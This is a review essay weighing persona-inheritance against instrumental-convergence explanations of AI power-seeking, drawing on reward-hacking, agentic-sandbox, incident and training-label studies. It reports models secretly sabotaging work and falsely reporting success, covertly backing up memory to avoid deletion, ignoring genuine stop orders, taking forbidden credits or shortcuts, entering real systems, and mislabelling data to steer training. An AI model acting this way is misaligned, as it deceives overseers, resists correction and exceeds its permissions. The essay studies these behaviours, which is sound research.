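Training rewarded the model for cheating, but the model also behaved badly in ways that training had not rewarded, such as helping malicious users. This fits better with a model that has come to play a dishonest character than with a means becoming an end, because a habit of cheating would explain only more cheating. A further experiment supports this reading. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. As with the insecure code that users had asked for, permission changed what the behaviour implied about the assistant.

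The rewards still trained the model to cheat whether or not it had permission, so the cheating itself is a learned means of getting reward. The sabotage is harder to classify. It could come from the malice of a dishonest character, or it could be a sensible way to keep cheating without being caught. Reward hacking therefore gives some support to both accounts, but the stronger evidence favours inherited character as the explanation for how the misbehaviour spread.

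The spread can also be narrower. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems and found that it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active. A test made up of short questions can evidently miss this kind of misbehaviour. Similarly, the Anthropic researchers found that safety training with chat-like examples made their model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

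## Power-seeking by models working as agents

Models working as agents take actions such as running commands or sending messages, see the results and then decide what to do next. An agent that gains extra access to a server can use it in whatever it does next, whereas points won in a prisoner's dilemma are useless once the game ends. Extra access, a larger budget or a delayed shutdown would help with many of the tasks people give agents, so an agent might seek power because it is useful. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would also have a chance to show it.

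In tests based on routine technical work, recent models seldom take more power than their task requires, and they are most likely to do so when the permitted way to finish it is blocked. In more dramatic scenarios, some models have secretly sabotaged the work of the people in charge, often for moral reasons. Neither kind of test has produced a clear case of a model seeking control for its own sake.

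### Seven models in charge of a server

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven leading models as administrators of a Linux computer in a sealed test environment. In each run, a model received ten tasks one after another, such as configuring a web server, and saw the results of automated tests as it worked. Each model completed ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The models could finish these tasks without seeking power, although extra power might have helped.

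Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. They looked for five kinds:

- self-preservation, such as making unauthorised copies of itself
- increased autonomy, such as giving itself permissions it does not need
- resource acquisition, such as taking computing time from other programs
- environment modification, such as disabling security monitoring or expanding the task
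- strategic concealment, such as deleting records of its actions.

Another model, acting as a judge, read the commands and the stated reasoning and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags and considered the other 11 tasks harmless. The researchers corrected each model's rate for the judge's false alarms. The last column of the table gives an average score from 0 to 1 for resisting an order to stop work, which they did not count as power-seeking.

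| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate | Resistance to stop orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest rate, but part of it reflects confusion. After finishing a task, the model sometimes started another one from the list, guessing from the task's name what the work involved. The judge counted this as environment modification, but Azarm and colleagues attribute some of it to hallucination. Unrequested work done by mistake goes beyond the task, but it isn't evidence that the model seeks control.

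To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect at least some power-seeking, but subtler cases would be harder to spot. The reviewers examined only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, and the corrected rates assume that the unexamined tasks were harmless too.

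### What a termination threat changed

In half of the runs, the prompt included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In half of the runs with this threat and half of those without it, the prompt included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The table shows how often the judge flagged power-seeking, before the correction.

| | No warning about shortcuts | Warning about shortcuts |
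|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| Termination threat | 1.00% | 2.14% |

Each figure covers 700 tasks, so the judge flagged 29 tasks without the threat and 22 with it. The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common overall. But this is weak evidence against self-preservation, because a model could avoid termination by passing more tests, and gaining power was at best an indirect way to do that.

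Azarm and colleagues report that under the threat of termination, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair failed tasks more often and wrote that it wanted to get above 70%. GPT-5.2 cheated more on the tests, and Grok 4 refused orders to stop work about twice as often. The threat seems to have changed behaviour in ways that could help a model stay above the threshold and avoid termination, as the instrumental-convergence account predicts. Refusing to stop could help because abandoning a task might lower the model's pass rate.

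The refusals can also be explained by mistaken suspicion. The orders to stop were genuine and carried a code from the model's original instructions, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of them as an attacker's tricks. Its stated reason was that a real order would come as a system message, which carries the developer's instructions, and not as a user message. The researchers had no way to send a system message mid-conversation, so the mistake was understandable. An agent that ignores genuine orders to stop is dangerous whatever the reason, but these refusals do not show that Claude valued staying in operation.

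### Does power-seeking track usefulness?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which the researchers could make a shortcut useless without changing whether the rules allowed it. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of money. The official procedure was to use less of the service and request more funds, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to disable shutdown controls or use an account with a higher computing quota.

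Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the rates for seven of the eight task versions, each run 210 times.

| Version | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but success described as critical | 1.9% |
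| Same, but success described as critical and existential | 1.4% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The rows with a permitted shortcut provide the best comparison. When the shortcut stopped being useful, its use fell from 8.1% to 0.5%, or one run in 210. Someone who enjoyed having other people's budgets or special accounts might have taken them anyway, and so might a system that had learned to value power as an end. The models almost never did, which favours the instrumental-convergence account over both alternatives.

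The result is limited because an ambitious character might not care about another team's cloud credits, and none of the tasks offered control over people. It also shows only that the models responded to what helped with their assigned task. The instrumental-convergence account makes the larger claim that systems with almost any goal tend to seek power, and testing that would require giving the same opportunity to models with very different goals.

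Blocking the official route had the largest effect, but even then models took the forbidden shortcut in fewer than one in five runs. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GPT-5.5 behaved as if it gave more weight to the rules than to finishing the task. An agent will not necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Thorstad argued this about robbing a bank, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation.

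Dramatic language made almost no difference. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found something similar in older models, which were much more likely to scheme when the prompt assigned them a long-term goal such as self-preservation. Pressure alone, such as a threat of replacement, added little. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, so their overall rates are too high to represent ordinary use. A model with an assigned goal of self-preservation may also just be following instructions.

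### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm to finish the task, and that their reasoning was biased, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real. The assessment found no attempt to conceal what had happened, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

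The models sought access because it helped with their task, so this was instrumental power-seeking with real consequences. But it differs from a case where a model administering a server takes privileges it doesn't need, because these models were assigned to break into a computer. They took that assignment too far, but the incidents show no sign that they wanted to keep the access or use it for anything else.

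Anthropic also re-ran parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with small changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not clearly change its actions. It gave up its original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

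Momentum resembles a means becoming an end, since the model continues an action after it has good reason to stop. However, the action still served the exercise, so single-minded pursuit of the task explains the behaviour equally well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which the two motives would lead to different behaviour. Suppose someone wants an agent to shut itself down. An agent that cared about this goal would do so, but one that had come to value progress towards the goal as if it were the goal may stay on indefinitely so that it can keep taking steps towards shutting down.

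### Does it arrive with other human traits?

The persona-inheritance account predicts that power-seeking will appear alongside traits such as vanity, paranoia and resentment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on why models act against the people they work for. Anthropic and its collaborators tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces and recorded the reasons the models gave.

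The researchers searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted them while testing particular models. They then ran each main scenario 20 times per model. The resulting rates do not estimate how often models behave this way in real use. They are also a poor basis for ranking models, since a model may look safe only because nobody found a scenario that would make it behave badly.

In the first case, an AI company planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected that this would prevent the model from withdrawing its consent. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of those, and in some of them it reported that the work had succeeded. Only one other model, Kimi K2.6, interfered secretly, once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the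 work without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was misreporting a safety result. After it failed to reach outsiders, it helped a hesitant employee write a question about how the result was obtained. The employee posted the question in a chat channel shared with researchers at other AI labs. In a fraud scenario, the models were mostly too obedient. DeepSeek V4 altered company records for a dishonest founder in all 20 runs, although GPT-5.5 sometimes disobeyed the founder by warning investors.

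The main exception to these moral reasons was Gemini's behavior in a scenario where it was supposed to accept shutdown gracefully. It wrote, "I can't risk being deleted", published a backup of its memory and asked readers to copy it. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it secretly made another. This is the clearest sign of self-preservation in the study, but it comes from a single scenario, which the researchers chose because the result was striking.

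Conscience and loyalty to other models are recognisably human motives, and many characters in stories lie or break rules for a good cause. This supports the idea that models draw on human characters, though these traits are quite different from vanity and resentment. The scenarios also supplied much of each model's character, so neither model had to invent a grievance or a cause. The fictional work history given to Gemini included its earlier objections and a manager who had restricted its right to post. The instructions for Claude Opus 4.5 told it to do the right thing even when that was hard.

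### Falsifying a label to influence training

Lynch and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the consequences of an action. They showed models 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help run a surveillance system. The models had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

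One version of the prompt said a "no" would help train future models not to refuse in this way. Another said a "yes" would, and a third didn't mention any effect on training. The table shows how often two Claude models gave the wrong answer, out of 90 attempts in each condition.

| Model | "No" trains refusals away | "Yes" trains refusals away | No stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
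| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% | 18.9% |

The conversations and correct answers were the same in all three conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused the differences. In their reasoning, some Claude models wrote that an honest label would make future models too obedient. They gave false labels to try to control how another model would develop, which is a kind of power.

This result fits both accounts. The models used that influence much more when it served a purpose, as the instrumental-convergence account predicts. But the purpose was to protect a particular moral outlook, which is part of the character that Anthropic trains Claude to have. In the same condition, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. We can't conclude that those models are more honest than Claude models, because the researchers selected conversations about issues that matter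 to Claude models.

When they could also decline to give a label, most Claude models usually did. Claude Opus 4.8 still gave a false label 16.7% of the time, even though declining would have let it avoid helping with the training without deceiving anyone.

### Does it respond to training about character?

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to changing the character while keeping the practical case for staying in operation the same. (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is another name for imitation training.) The researchers trained models on answers to questions such as "Are you alive?" In one set, the answers said that the model's continued operation mattered to it and that shutdown would lose unfinished work. In another set, the answers still recommended continuing and mentioned such losses, but expressed no personal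 stake.

The researchers then tested the models in 36 simulated situations involving shutdown, replacement and similar events. The models trained on answers with a personal stake showed the strongest self-preservation. This supports the persona-inheritance account, because both sets of answers gave practical reasons to continue, but only the answers with a personal stake portrayed a character who cared about its own survival.

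However, the training exposed the models to the attitude that the test measured, so it is not surprising that they adopted it. The test also gave high scores for words alone. One model scored 8 out of 10 for arguing clearly in favour of staying on, even though it did not refuse to shut down or deceive anyone. The experiment shows that training can make a model argue for its survival, but not that training can make it seize control.

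### Does it grow with outcome-based training?

The instrumental-convergence account predicts more power-seeking after outcome-based training if the training makes a model more capable and goal-directed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this prediction with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

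The researchers gave each copy the same 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. A judge model decided whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour.

| Point in training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation training | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Outcome-based training, step 200 | 46.1% |
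| Outcome-based training, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Instrumental behaviour rose during preference training and early outcome-based training, then fell well below its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation training to 22.4% in the final version. These results are evidence against the simple prediction that rewarding outcomes makes a model seek power.

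These results count less against the idea that models come to value the means that training rewards them for using. Extra resources or a delayed shutdown don't help a model solve a mathematics problem, so this training gave it little reason to learn to seek them. Training rewarded Anthropic's model directly for cheating, and the model then developed other kinds of misconduct. The behavior a reward encourages may therefore matter more than whether the reward depends on outcomes.

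The measurements are also uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, so if the later copies reasoned for longer, the judge may not have seen their decisions. Because the models only wrote answers, the study does not show what they would have done as agents.

Anthropic likewise found no simple link between reinforcement learning and the biased reasoning in its incidents. This reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as training continued. Adding exercises designed to improve alignment reduced it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

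### Tests and stories as rival explanations

A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, or it may do what it thinks the test calls for. In the first case described by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its stated suspicion made little difference. But models do not always write down what they suspect. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Some good behaviour in tests may therefore depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

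Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used more ordinary tasks. The models clearly mentioned a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and they took the shortcut in just one of those 11. Stated suspicion of a test therefore cannot explain most of the shortcuts, although unstated suspicion might have kept the rate of shortcuts low.

The incidents suggest that believing a situation is simulated may not fully explain why models misbehave in it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when separate copies saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Its stated belief looks partly like an excuse for continuing. In a simulated repeat of the incident, newer Claude models acted harmfully less often, and only after stating that their surroundings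 were simulated.

Role-play is harder to rule out. A story about an AI system facing shutdown resembles much science fiction, and a model may continue it the way such stories usually go. A model that misunderstands its instructions can also seem to rebel. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that some early experiments reported frequent resistance to shutdown, but later analysis traced much of it to ambiguous instructions.

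Under the persona-inheritance account, the Assistant is itself a character that the model plays, so explaining a behaviour as role-play does not fully rule out a motive. The important question is whether the model plays the same character outside the test. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and found none that gave strong grounds for generalising to real use. For strategic deception, they could not tell whether models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns that artificial prompts had triggered. They rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality rather than the probability of loss of control.

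A better test would offer a model the same extra control in a routine office task and in a story that resembles science fiction, and make the control useful in half the runs of each. Whether the model takes the control should depend mainly on the setting if it is acting out a familiar story, and mainly on the control's usefulness if it is reasoning instrumentally.
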